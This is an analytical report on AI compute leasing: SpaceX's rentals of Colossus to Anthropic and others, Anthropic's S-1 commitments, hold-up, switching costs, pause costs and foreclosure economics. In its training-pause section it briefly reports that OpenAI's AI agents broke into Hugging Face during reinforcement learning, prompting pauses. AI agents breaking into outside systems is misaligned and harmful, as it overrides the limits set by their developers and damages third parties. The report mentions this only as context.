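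Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the number of arithmetic operations that training a model strictly requires, divided by the number the chips could have done in the same time at full speed. xAI's MFU was about 11%, according to The Information, which cited a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival firm told the publication that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to get above 40%, but called 11% appallingly low.

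A chip with an MFU of 11% may be in use all day but spend much of that time waiting for data from memory or for other chips to finish their part of the calculation. Wccftech's headline, *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, confuses MFU with the share of chips in use, and so wrongly implies that nearly half a million chips were unused. Wccftech puts Meta's and Google's MFU at 43% to 46% and xAI's target at 50%.

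Low MFU makes renting attractive for a different reason than low occupancy does. A company that gets 11% of peak speed from a chip gets about a quarter of the work that a company at 40% would, so the more efficient company can afford to pay more than the chip is worth to its owner. But engineers can fix low MFU. If xAI reached its target of 50%, each chip would do four and a half times as much training as before, and SpaceX might regret renting it out. The MFU figure describes training, while Anthropic said it would use Colossus mainly for inference, so the comparison doesn't show how much more Anthropic gets from the same machines.

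Part of the problem was specific to Colossus 1. SpaceX had planned to train Grok on three campuses joined into one cluster, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug. The other two sites were more than 16 kilometres from Colossus 1, and signals took too long to travel that distance. Colossus 1 also had ageing network equipment and a mix of Nvidia's older Hopper chips and newer Blackwell chips. The chips in a large training run have to work in step, so the slow ones hold back the fast ones. The other two sites use Blackwell chips more uniformly.

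Mixed chips are less of a handicap for inference, where a slow chip delays only the requests it is handling. SpaceX could have used Colossus 1 to serve Grok's users, but Tom's Hardware suggests that the site may have had more capacity than they required. According to Bug, monthly downloads of the Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January 2026 to about 8.3 million in April. Part of that fall was a return to normal, because January's peak coincided with a scandal over sexualised images that Grok had generated. Daily users fell much less, from 13.9 million to 12.2 million. Even so, SpaceX gave up little by renting out the site, whether the alternative was training or serving Grok's users.

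The same reasoning applies less well to Colossus II. SpaceX was training Grok 5 there when it agreed to let Anthropic use part of the site. The site's chips were newer and better suited to a large training run, so SpaceX had a more valuable use to weigh against the rent.

### What renting changed inside SpaceX

SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than nine times as much as a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*. It made an operating profit of $431 million, compared with a loss of $1.7 billion in the same quarter of 2025. The division had lost $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026, before it began collecting rent on its chips, as The Deep Dive noted in May, and $1.26 billion in the second, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

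KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* reports that most of the division's revenue came from renting out computing capacity, and names a third tenant, the AI developer Reflection AI. The division also includes the social network X, Grok and Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports that SpaceX credited the growth to new cloud contracts, Cursor and wider use of Grok. Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, says SpaceX makes more than half its money from renting to Anthropic and Google. That is slightly too high, because the whole division brought in 52% of SpaceX's revenue, including X, Cursor and Grok, so rent alone was probably a little under half.

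Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month once SpaceX had brought the computing capacity into service. Grok had never earned anything comparable. Morningstar calculated that the AI division, excluding X's older advertising business, supplied 6.7% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, or about $1.25 billion for the whole year.

Operating profit leaves out most of what SpaceX is spending to grow, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over its working life. KSL reports that the AI division took $16.4 billion of the company's $19.6 billion in capital spending in the third quarter. That is more than twice the division's revenue, and more than its AI spending in all of 2025, which Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* puts at $12.7 billion. SpaceX as a whole spent $10 billion more cash in the quarter than it took in. KSL reports that SpaceX expects capital spending to stay near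 its third-quarter level, but Hargreaves Lansdown gives a company forecast of $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter.

SpaceX has also forecast revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027. If the forecast is right, Anthropic's full fee would be 25% to 28% of the total, compared with about 45% if the rest of the business did not grow. But the known Anthropic and Google contracts, plus everything else SpaceX earned in the third quarter, add up to at least $11 billion less than the forecast. Musk said in November that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts, but neither company has announced a contract for it.

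Musk also changed how the division judged its work. In August he temporarily renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to the New York Times report, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) summarises. *Elon Musk mühendislere patladı*, in the Turkish newspaper Takvim, gives a longer version of his messages. Musk told engineers that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was behind would have to leave, because waste was a betrayal of their team. He asked for weekly reports justifying their use of computing power. He wrote that competitiveness ultimately depended on revenue per GPU, not benchmark scores.

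The contracts show how high that standard is. The full fee that Anthropic agreed to in May works out at about $3,850 per GPU each month, and Google's at about $8,360. An internal team that uses 1,000 GPUs therefore has to compete with a tenant who would pay between $3.9 million and $8.4 million a month for them. A team that sells a product can point to its sales, but one testing a new way to train models has no revenue to report, however good the idea is. If Musk applied the standard literally, SpaceX would rent out every chip that wasn't serving customers, including those training the next Grok. It hasn't done that, so he presumably makes exceptions for work he considers important.

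Several projects have since shrunk or ended. SpaceX reportedly stopped work on its AI companions in September and moved Tesla engineers from the Digital Optimus project to work on Grok's core abilities. In November it broke up the team of about 60 people behind Grok Imagine, which generates images and video. The product remains available, and a small group stayed to maintain it, according to Infobae's *SpaceX despidió a unas 60 personas del equipo que crea videos* (2026). SpaceX had not confirmed the cuts when Infobae published.

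### Does the rent pay for research or replace it?

Kitson (2026) concludes in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* that SpaceX is in effect funding its own growth by supplying its competitors. On this view, the rents pay for data centres that Grok can use later. SpaceX plans to invest $74 billion in new sites in Texas and Arizona. The opposite view is that the rents have turned the AI division into a landlord that keeps chips for its own researchers only when nobody will pay more for them.

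The funding argument is stronger for chips than for cash. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September, up from 0.6 gigawatts a year earlier, according to Gulf News. At Colossus 1's power per chip, Anthropic's original 325,000 GPUs and Google's 110,000 would take up about 0.6 gigawatts. The true figure was probably higher, because Anthropic's agreement had grown over the summer and newer chips draw more power. Even if the two tenants took up 0.9 gigawatts, SpaceX would have had 0.8 left for Reflection AI and its own use. SpaceX therefore probably had more capacity for itself than a year before, when it was rarely short of chips.

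The cash has not yet paid for research directly. The division's operating profit was less than 3% of its capital spending in the quarter. Rents cover part of the cost of new data centres, and investors cover the rest. Hargreaves Lansdown expects SpaceX to need more money within six months and thinks that, on optimistic assumptions, it could fund itself by 2028. Until then, each new data centre increases the pressure to find tenants quickly, which makes it harder to reserve the site for Grok.

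The cancelled projects are weaker evidence of displacement than they first appear, because a developer short of chips has reason to cut an expensive, second-rate product whether or not it rents any out. Video takes far more computing power than text, and independent tests reportedly put Grok Imagine behind the best competing products. Infobae notes that OpenAI also dropped its video tool, Sora, in 2026 because of the computing cost, and moved resources to programming and business software. OpenAI was not renting out raw compute. At SpaceX, the engineers from Digital Optimus went to work on Grok itself, so that decision increased the effort on its main model.

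Staff losses don't clearly support the displacement argument either. By the time SpaceX signed its first lease with Anthropic in May, more than 50 researchers and engineers had left since the merger with xAI, including the leaders of Grok's programming and voice work. At least 11 went to Meta and at least seven to Thinking Machines Lab, another AI developer. Renting can't have caused departures that came before it, but those departures may have made renting more attractive, since a chip is worth less to a lab with fewer researchers to use it.

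The revenue-per-GPU standard is the best evidence that renting out chips could displace research. It gives SpaceX's managers a reason to refuse chips to research that may take years to earn money, and outsiders would have no way to know which experiments were not run. A clearer test would come if training Grok required a large block of chips that a tenant was using. SpaceX could then give notice and lose billions of dollars a year in rent, or keep the tenant and train a smaller model. It has not yet reported taking back any capacity.

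### The comparison with Amazon

KSL describes SpaceX's AI business as closer to a cloud provider's than to an AI lab's. The obvious precedent is Amazon, an online shop that became the largest cloud company after launching Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2006. In the popular account, Amazon bought servers for the Christmas rush and began renting them out because they stood idle the rest of the year.

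Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, has called it a myth that AWS began as a way to rent out the shop's spare servers, and said that AWS would have used up that capacity within two months of its launch. Amazon would also have needed the servers back from November until January each year, when customers would still have needed them to run their websites. The idea for AWS came from Amazon's work on giving its own programmers a standard way to get computing power and storage. In 2003 two of its engineers, Chris Pinkham and Benjamin Black, suggested selling virtual servers to outsiders. Amazon then bought machines to meet those customers' demand.

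The popular story that AWS began by renting out spare capacity fits SpaceX better than Amazon, because SpaceX did start by renting out a data centre it had built for itself and couldn't fill. AWS is a good precedent for a side business growing large enough to support its parent, but a poor guide to whether SpaceX can rent out chips and still build a leading model. Servers were easy to buy in 2006, so Amazon's retail business gave up nothing when AWS took on another customer. Frontier chips are scarce, and SpaceX needs the same ones for Grok that its tenants want.

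AWS also had many customers from early on. Most were small, and many built their software around its services, which would have made leaving expensive. SpaceX has three known tenants. Two of them are among the world's most capable AI developers, run their own software and have other suppliers.

SpaceX is becoming more like Amazon in one respect, because it is building for tenants. It expects to have about 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and to add another 10 in 2027, far more than Grok has ever needed. The purchase price does matter for those chips. The 2027 expansion would cost $300 billion to $500 billion at Hargreaves Lansdown's estimate of the cost per gigawatt. Even at the full rent Anthropic agreed to in May, SpaceX would need about 11 to 18 months of full occupancy to recover that, not counting running costs. Its largest tenants have so far committed for only a few months at a time.

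## How frontier labs depend on rented compute

SpaceX's compute customers will soon be able to leave at 90 days' notice, but frontier labs rent most of their computing power on much longer contracts. Anthropic's S-1 is the best public account of these contracts. It describes nine large supply arrangements, the longest running to 2036. Anthropic has to pay for much of the capacity even if it doesn't use it.

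### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic has promised to spend minimum amounts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, however much computing power it uses. In October the minimums were $114.5 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised Google's figure to $121.3 billion in an amended filing on 2 November. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) says that Anthropic can leave any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft never delivers the capacity.

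The table follows the list in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), with Google's newer minimum.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Kind of figure | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | About $161.2 billion | Rent on five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | TPUs | $121.3 billion, to 2033 | Minimum | Serious breach by Google |
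| Amazon | Trainium and others | $110.0 billion, to 2036 | Minimum | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | $44.9 billion, to 2033 | Minimum | Serious breach, or for undelivered capacity |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Maximum | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Nscale (a neocloud) | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | Maximum | Serious breach or missed targets |
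| Lambda (a neocloud) | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | Contract value | Serious breach or missed delivery; either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure its building in time |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | Over $20 billion | Estimate | Serious breach by AMD |
| Google and others | TPUs | $125–150 billion, delivered 2028–2031 | Estimate | Not stated |

The Broadcom leases and the three cloud spending minimums total about $437 billion, and Anthropic has few ways to exit them. The SpaceX figure is only a maximum.

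Anthropic is also trying to rely less on its competitors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners secure land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing power from them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by TeraWulf, a data-centre company. It also describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, with about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Under these arrangements, Anthropic would still rent computing power, but from companies that do not train rival models.

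### Why the totals differ

Press estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments range from about $450 billion to $807 billion, mainly because reporters used different drafts of its IPO filing and added up different kinds of figures. The headline figure in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. Reuters said Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of that spending or had to pay it regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The remaining 20% is about $104 billion. The draft listed up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX, which was therefore probably most of the spending Anthropic could avoid.

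Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion adds the estimate for future TPUs to $417 billion of signed deals. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives "at least" $475 billion for the cloud contracts, but that sum includes the maximums for SpaceX and Nscale, so it isn't a true minimum. Tom's Hardware got $782 billion to $807 billion by adding every deal Anthropic named, whether the figure was a minimum, a maximum or an estimate. MarketWatch also got $807 billion, probably in the same way.

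Anthropic put its compute commitments at $895.4 billion on 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company raised this to $900.9 billion eight days later. The official total is larger than the press totals, even though it excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments under arrangements that National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) describes as having no fixed dollar commitments. These are probably the future TPUs and the AMD deal. Without those two, the deals in the table come to about $644 billion, so at least $250 billion of the official total comes from commitments not in the table. Long leases on data centres would explain much of it, since the obligations run to 2045.

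### Can Anthropic pay?

Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It raised another $79 billion before fees by selling about 956 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). A private sale raised $26 billion more, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic therefore has more than three times what it owes in the first year.

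The later bills are harder to cover. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the total to come due before the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first year. Its revenue in October was running at $81 billion a year, and it has many other costs.

Anthropic has committed to pay for computing capacity, but most of its customers have not committed to keep buying from it. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed nine times in ten. Anthropic had committed to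 far more capacity by September 2026, so his remark is weak evidence of how cautious its current contracts are.

### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The capacity it used grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while Anthropic spent $6.8 billion. OpenAI has postponed its share offering to 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so investors have no public prospectus to help them compare the minimum commitments and exit rights in its compute contracts with those in Anthropic's.

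OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips, so it can move work between suppliers without rewriting much software, but a shortage of Nvidia chips would affect all its main suppliers at once. Anthropic uses more kinds of chip but has concentrated many of them in a few places. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by electrical power, at the end of 2025. Amazon's Indiana campus alone held the equivalent of 470,000 H100s, or about 40% of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total computing power.

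### What the labs use the chips for

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most $2.38 billion (27%) of this went on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's analysis. Free use of Claude took up to $640 million. At least $5.93 billion (about 66%) went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, serving customers took up to 44% of a much smaller bill. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, which can't be right if the total was $8.95 billion. He may have used the whole research budget, including salaries.

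Anthropic usually buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeds that capacity, it rents more at short notice, generally at a higher price per unit. In the third quarter its compute bill rose 77% to $9.86 billion, and about half of that was short-term. Rijo links the short-term spending to Anthropic's swing from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Each dollar spent on computing brought in about $1.72 of revenue, down from $2.08 the quarter before.

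If Anthropic is SpaceX's Customer B, about half of its third-quarter compute bill went to SpaceX. SpaceX would probably have supplied less than half of Anthropic's computing power, since short-term capacity costs more.

### How hold-up works

Hold-up occurs when one party worsens the terms after the other has become dependent on the contract. A lab starts to become dependent when it commits to a supplier and turns down other offers, because those chips go to someone else. Its engineers then spend months adapting its software to the supplier's machines. Later the lab takes on a deadline, such as a launch date, or customers who expect Claude or ChatGPT to answer today. The supplier can then ask for a higher price or give the lab's machines lower priority for repairs. The lab would have refused those terms at the start, but refusing them now means missing the deadline or failing to serve its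 customers.

Suppose a lab rents a cluster for $100 million a month and earns $200 million a month from it, while a second supplier offers the same capacity for $110 million a month. Before signing, the lab would have paid the first supplier no more than $110 million a month. A year later, the first supplier gives 90 days' notice that it will end the lease unless the lab accepts a higher rent. The second supplier needs six months to prepare its machines, so switching would leave the lab without a cluster for three months. Over the two years after the first lease ends, switching would cost the lab $560 million: $300 million in lost revenue after subtracting the saved rent, $50 million to adapt its software, and $210 million from paying $10 million a month more than before for the remaining 21 months.

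Leaving would therefore cost $560 million over the two years, or about $23 million a month, so the lab does better by staying as long as the new rent is below about $123 million a month. Six months' notice would remove the gap between the clusters and lower that limit to about $112 million. If instead the lab's software already ran on the new machines, the limit would fall only to about $121 million. In this example, the supplier's power to raise the rent comes mainly from the three months when the lab would have nothing to run on.

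Anthropic told investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", which would be a form of hold-up if their contracts allowed it. Musk's remark in June that SpaceX might renew Anthropic's deal at a higher price is an example of how a supplier could raise the possibility of hold-up. Neither statement is evidence that hold-up has occurred.

Suppliers are exposed to hold-up too. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Amazon uses its Rainier data-centre campus exclusively for Anthropic's models. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Trainium chips, and few other labs have software ready for them. Without a minimum payment, Anthropic could demand a discount once Amazon had built the campus. The take-or-pay clause prevents this, which is probably one reason Amazon wanted it.

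### Which protections work

A lab can protect itself by renting from several suppliers, but this works best if some of them have spare capacity. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it can serve. If one supplier withdrew, the others' machines would already be busy, and Anthropic would have to stop some work. Having several suppliers still limits how much computing power it can lose at once, and it can negotiate with the remaining suppliers for more.

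The suppliers are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Around half of Tom's Hardware's $807 billion total is for Google's TPUs, although some of the money goes to Broadcom and others. A manufacturing problem with TPUs could affect several of these contracts at once. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic could therefore lose sales as well as access to chips in a serious dispute with one of them.

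Using several kinds of chip helps if a lab can move its work between them. Copying a model's weights is easy, but the software that makes the model run fast is specific to the chip. Much of it consists of kernels, small programs that control how a chip fetches and multiplies numbers. Engineers usually write kernels for Nvidia chips with Nvidia's CUDA tools, while Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have their own tools. The chips also differ in memory and in how many can exchange data at full speed, so engineers must divide a large model among them differently. They must then check that the model still gives good answers, because each kind of chip rounds numbers slightly differently and the differences can build up.

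A lab that moves between two suppliers of the same Nvidia chip avoids most of this work. A lab using Trainium nearly always has to change chips when it changes supplier, because Amazon is the only large supplier of Trainium. TPUs fall in between, because Google designs them all but labs can increasingly rent them from other companies. A lab can move inference gradually, a few requests at a time, while a large training run can't continue until the whole new cluster works.

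No lab has published the cost of moving a workload between Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips. Anthropic says that the software it uses to spread work across these and AMD's chips took "years of significant investment to build". A rough calculation suggests that engineers' pay is the smaller part of the cost. If 100 engineers cost $1 million a year each and spend six months on the move, their pay comes to $50 million. If the work then runs at 80% of its former speed on chips that rent for $3.1 billion a month, as much as Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX, the lab loses $620 million worth of computing every month until its engineers restore the speed. The 80% is an assumption, but even at 98% the loss would be $62 million a month, more than the engineers' pay for the whole move.

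Anthropic already runs on all these chips, so it has done part of this work. A lab that has used only Nvidia chips would have to start from the beginning, which could take longer than a 90-day notice period.

Long contracts protect a lab from being cut off by its supplier, and Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google are hard for it to lose or leave. But the public summaries give only the minimum spending, not how much computing power it buys. If the supplier can change its prices, the same $110 billion could buy less than Anthropic expected. A lab can also end up paying for old chips when newer ones are much cheaper to run. Long contracts don't guarantee delivery on time either. Microsoft told investors in October that some GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late, Sean reports. Anthropic can cancel capacity that hasn't been delivered, but it would still lack the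 chips it needed.

Some suppliers also control money that Anthropic may need. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones. If reaching a milestone depends on Amazon delivering chips, a late delivery could delay both the capacity and the financing. The summaries don't describe the milestones in enough detail to confirm this.

A notice period helps only if it is at least as long as it takes to find and prepare a replacement. Ninety days is probably enough to replace a few thousand standard GPUs. It is short for hundreds of thousands, since even SpaceX needed six months for the first 200 megawatts of Colossus II.

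### Losing a tenth of the chips

Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 gives a rough idea of how a lab would respond if a supplier withdrew a tenth of the lab's computing power. Suppose the lab has 100 units and uses 66 for training, research and its own work, 27 for paying customers and 7 for free users. It gets 90 days' notice and finds no replacement.

| What the lab cuts | Before | After | Effect |
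|---|---|---|---|
| Training, research and its own use | 66 | 56 | 15% less; a year's work takes about 14 months |
| Service to paying customers | 27 | 17 | 37% less |
| Free use, and then research | 7 and 66 | 0 and 63 | No free service; about 5% less research |

If Anthropic cut service by 37% and revenue fell in proportion, it would lose over $6 billion a quarter, based on its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, and save about $1 billion in rent. It would therefore probably cut free use and research first. Those cuts would lose it little revenue at first, but they could delay or weaken its next model and drive customers away the next year.

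The notice period matters most to a lab with a training run under way. A run with less than 90 days left when notice is given could finish on time. If the run had 180 days left and used all the research capacity, the second half would take 106 days instead of 90, a tolerable delay of about two weeks. The problem is more serious if the lost machines are the only cluster large enough for the run, because the lab would then have to stop the run or redesign it for a smaller cluster.

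Anthropic could lose much more than a tenth of its computing capacity. SpaceX's full fee of $9.3 billion a quarter is nearly as much as Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter. If SpaceX supplied a third of Anthropic's capacity and that third were lost, Anthropic would have to halve its research or end free use and nearly all paid service. Anthropic planned to use SpaceX's chips mainly for subscribers, but it could move their requests to other machines and cut research instead.

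### From trailing labs to leading ones

Renting lets computing power move quickly to the lab that can earn the most from it. In the largest deals so far, SpaceX, whose Grok had been losing users, has rented chips to Anthropic and Google. Judging by the contract price, Anthropic rented the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s in its first deal with SpaceX, which would have added nearly half to the 1.19 million it was using at the end of 2025. Building a site the size of Colossus 1 would have taken Anthropic much longer than renting one.

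Renting compute may speed up the leading labs. Even if Anthropic uses SpaceX's chips only to answer customers, that frees some of its other chips for research. But leading labs have more money than their rivals and would probably outbid them for new chips anyway, so some of the gain is just getting computing power sooner. No one has measured how much sooner a model arrived because of a rental deal.

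Renting out compute may also leave fewer companies at the frontier. A developer that can collect billions in rent has less reason to spend years trying to catch up. If it keeps renting out its best clusters, it may lose the researchers it would need to compete at the frontier again. SpaceX's case doesn't yet prove this, because the company has probably also added chips for its own use.

Some of today's leading labs exist because they could rent computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of their chips, so without a rental market the frontier labs would probably be Google, Meta and a few other companies rich enough to build their own data centres. A lab that is behind can also rent chips from a rival. In late 2026 Meta, whose models were not ahead of Google's, was negotiating to rent Google's TPUs.

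Smaller labs gain because they can rent GPUs for a month even if they could not afford to buy them. At $3 an hour each, 1,000 GPUs cost about $2.2 million a month to rent. Buying them would cost $50 million, based on the earlier figure of $50,000 per GPU, which includes a share of the building. Reflection AI, the third developer known to rent computing power from SpaceX, is much younger than Anthropic or Google.

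Being allowed to rent chips is of little use to a smaller lab if large labs have already reserved them. Anthropic has signed for up to about $86 billion of capacity with Nscale and Lambda, the kind of company a smaller lab would otherwise rent from, and CoreWeave has sold nearly all its capacity. New data centres may ease the shortage. Until then, the rental market probably lets a small lab run experiments and serve a modest number of users, but gives it little chance of assembling a frontier-sized cluster.

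### What a training pause costs

In the summer and autumn of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training for safety reasons. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September, after another incident, it announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Anthropic also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning. It disclosed in its S-1 filing that it had delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

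A take-or-pay contract makes a pause more expensive, because the lab owes the same rent even if it stops. But as with chips a company owns, the bill alone is no reason to continue. The decision should depend on whether the lab has another good use for the machines.

Anthropic can usually find other uses for computing power freed by a pause in research, because it treats its computing power as one shared pool and has more demand than it can serve. If research took 66% of its third-quarter compute bill, as in the first half of the year, it cost about $2.2 billion a month. Pausing a quarter of that work for a month would free about $540 million of computing. If Anthropic moved 80% of those chips to customers or safer research, it would waste only about $110 million. These sums are illustrative, since Anthropic has not published the cost of its pause. A pause that also stopped the lab from running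 its newest model for customers would leave fewer other uses for the chips.

A longer pause postpones revenue from a lab's next model while the lab keeps paying its bills, which for Anthropic average nearly $6 billion a month in the year to September 2027. Anthropic has told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. With its present cash, it could afford a pause of a few months. But its average bill is much higher from late 2027, so managers unsure whether a danger justified a pause would have a stronger financial reason to keep training.

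The pauses of 2026 show that a lab can stop for several weeks despite large compute bills, but they don't show how many pauses labs rejected because of cost. They were also short, and a lab may find it easier to stop when its main rival has stopped too. The commentator thezvi concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. If so, the fear of falling behind may discourage pauses more than the cost of rented compute does.

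Short contracts make a long pause in training cheaper, since a lab can hand back chips it no longer needs. Once the initial periods of its SpaceX contracts end in 2027, Anthropic could save about $3.1 billion a month by leaving, though most of its commitments to Amazon and Google would remain. But SpaceX could then use those chips to train Grok or rent them to another lab, so one developer's pause could give more computing power to a competitor that was still training.

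## Competition when the supplier is also a rival

SpaceX earns more when Anthropic rents more chips, but Anthropic may use those chips to win customers from Grok. Any company that supplies a competitor has this conflict of interest. Economists studied it long before AI, often in industries such as telephones, electricity and railways, where one company owned a network that its competitors needed.

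Foreclosure occurs when a supplier refuses to serve a rival, or serves it badly, to gain in the market where the two compete. A cloud company could foreclose a rival AI lab by refusing to rent it chips, charging it more, delivering late or handling its repairs last.

### The case for refusing and the case for selling

Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit by making its competitors' supplies more expensive. Competitors with higher costs raise their prices or serve fewer customers, so the company can take some of those customers or raise its own prices. This strategy can be profitable from the start, even if no competitor closes, whereas predatory pricing requires a company to sell at a loss in the hope of charging more once its competitors have closed.

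*Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (1990), by Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Steven Salop, models a market with two suppliers and two manufacturers. At first the suppliers compete for both manufacturers, which keeps prices low. Then one supplier merges with one manufacturer and stops selling to the other. The remaining supplier no longer has a competitor for the second manufacturer's business, so it raises its price. That manufacturer then has to charge more and loses business to the merged company. Similarly, if Google stopped renting chips to Anthropic, Anthropic would be harmed partly because Amazon and Microsoft could then charge it more.

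David Reiffen found a weakness in this argument in 1992. Once the remaining supplier has raised its price, the merged company could make money by undercutting it, so there is little reason to believe that it will keep refusing to sell. With AI chips, a company can solve this problem by using the chips itself or signing a long lease with someone else, because it then has none left to sell.

The opposing view is that a supplier usually earns most by selling to whoever pays most. Robert Bork made the best-known case for it in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). Suppose an hour on a chip earns $10 for a rival with a popular model and only $6 for the supplier. At any rent between $6 and $10 an hour, both companies earn more than if the supplier uses the chip itself, and the supplier profits from the rival's better model without building one.

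SpaceX's first lease with Anthropic fits Bork's view well, since Grok had too few users to fill Colossus 1. But the $10 and $6 include only what the chip earns in that hour. If the rival uses the chip to develop a model that takes customers from the supplier for years, a rent of $8 may be too low.

### When refusal pays

A supplier can compare the two options with a single calculation. Refusal pays when the profit from customers who switch to the supplier's own model exceeds the rent it gives up, less what the next tenant would pay. In symbols, refusal pays if

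d × m × L > R − N

L is the revenue the rival loses without the chips, d is the share of that revenue that moves to the supplier's model, and m is the part of each dollar the supplier keeps after the cost of serving those customers. R is the rent the rival was paying and N is the rent from the next tenant.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a supplier rents a cluster to a rival for $1 billion a month, and the rival earns $1.5 billion a month from it. If the supplier withdraws the cluster and the rival can't find other chips, the rival loses that revenue and some of its customers move to the supplier, which keeps half of any revenue it gains as profit. A supplier with a weak model might capture 5% of the lost revenue, for a profit of $37.5 million a month, while one with a strong model might capture 40%, for a profit of $300 million a month.

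| Next tenant pays, per month | Rent given up | Share that must switch for refusal to break even | Weak seller's result | Strong seller's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 billion | More than 100% | Loses $963 million | Loses $700 million |
| $600 million | $400 million | 53% | Loses $363 million | Loses $100 million |
| $900 million | $100 million | 13% | Loses $63 million | Gains $200 million |
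| $980 million | $20 million | 3% | Gains $18 million | Gains $280 million |

When chips are scarce, refusing a rival costs the seller little because another tenant will pay nearly the same rent. The rival loses more customers because it can't replace the chips. When chips are plentiful, the rival might replace nine-tenths of the cluster and lose only $150 million of revenue. Even a strong seller would then gain only $30 million a month by refusing, and it would give up $400 million in rent if the next tenant paid $600 million.

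SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers for the capacity Anthropic uses, which implies that it could stop supplying Anthropic at little cost. WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* adds that SpaceX expected to sign more such contracts, and that Musk said he was already talking to other companies.

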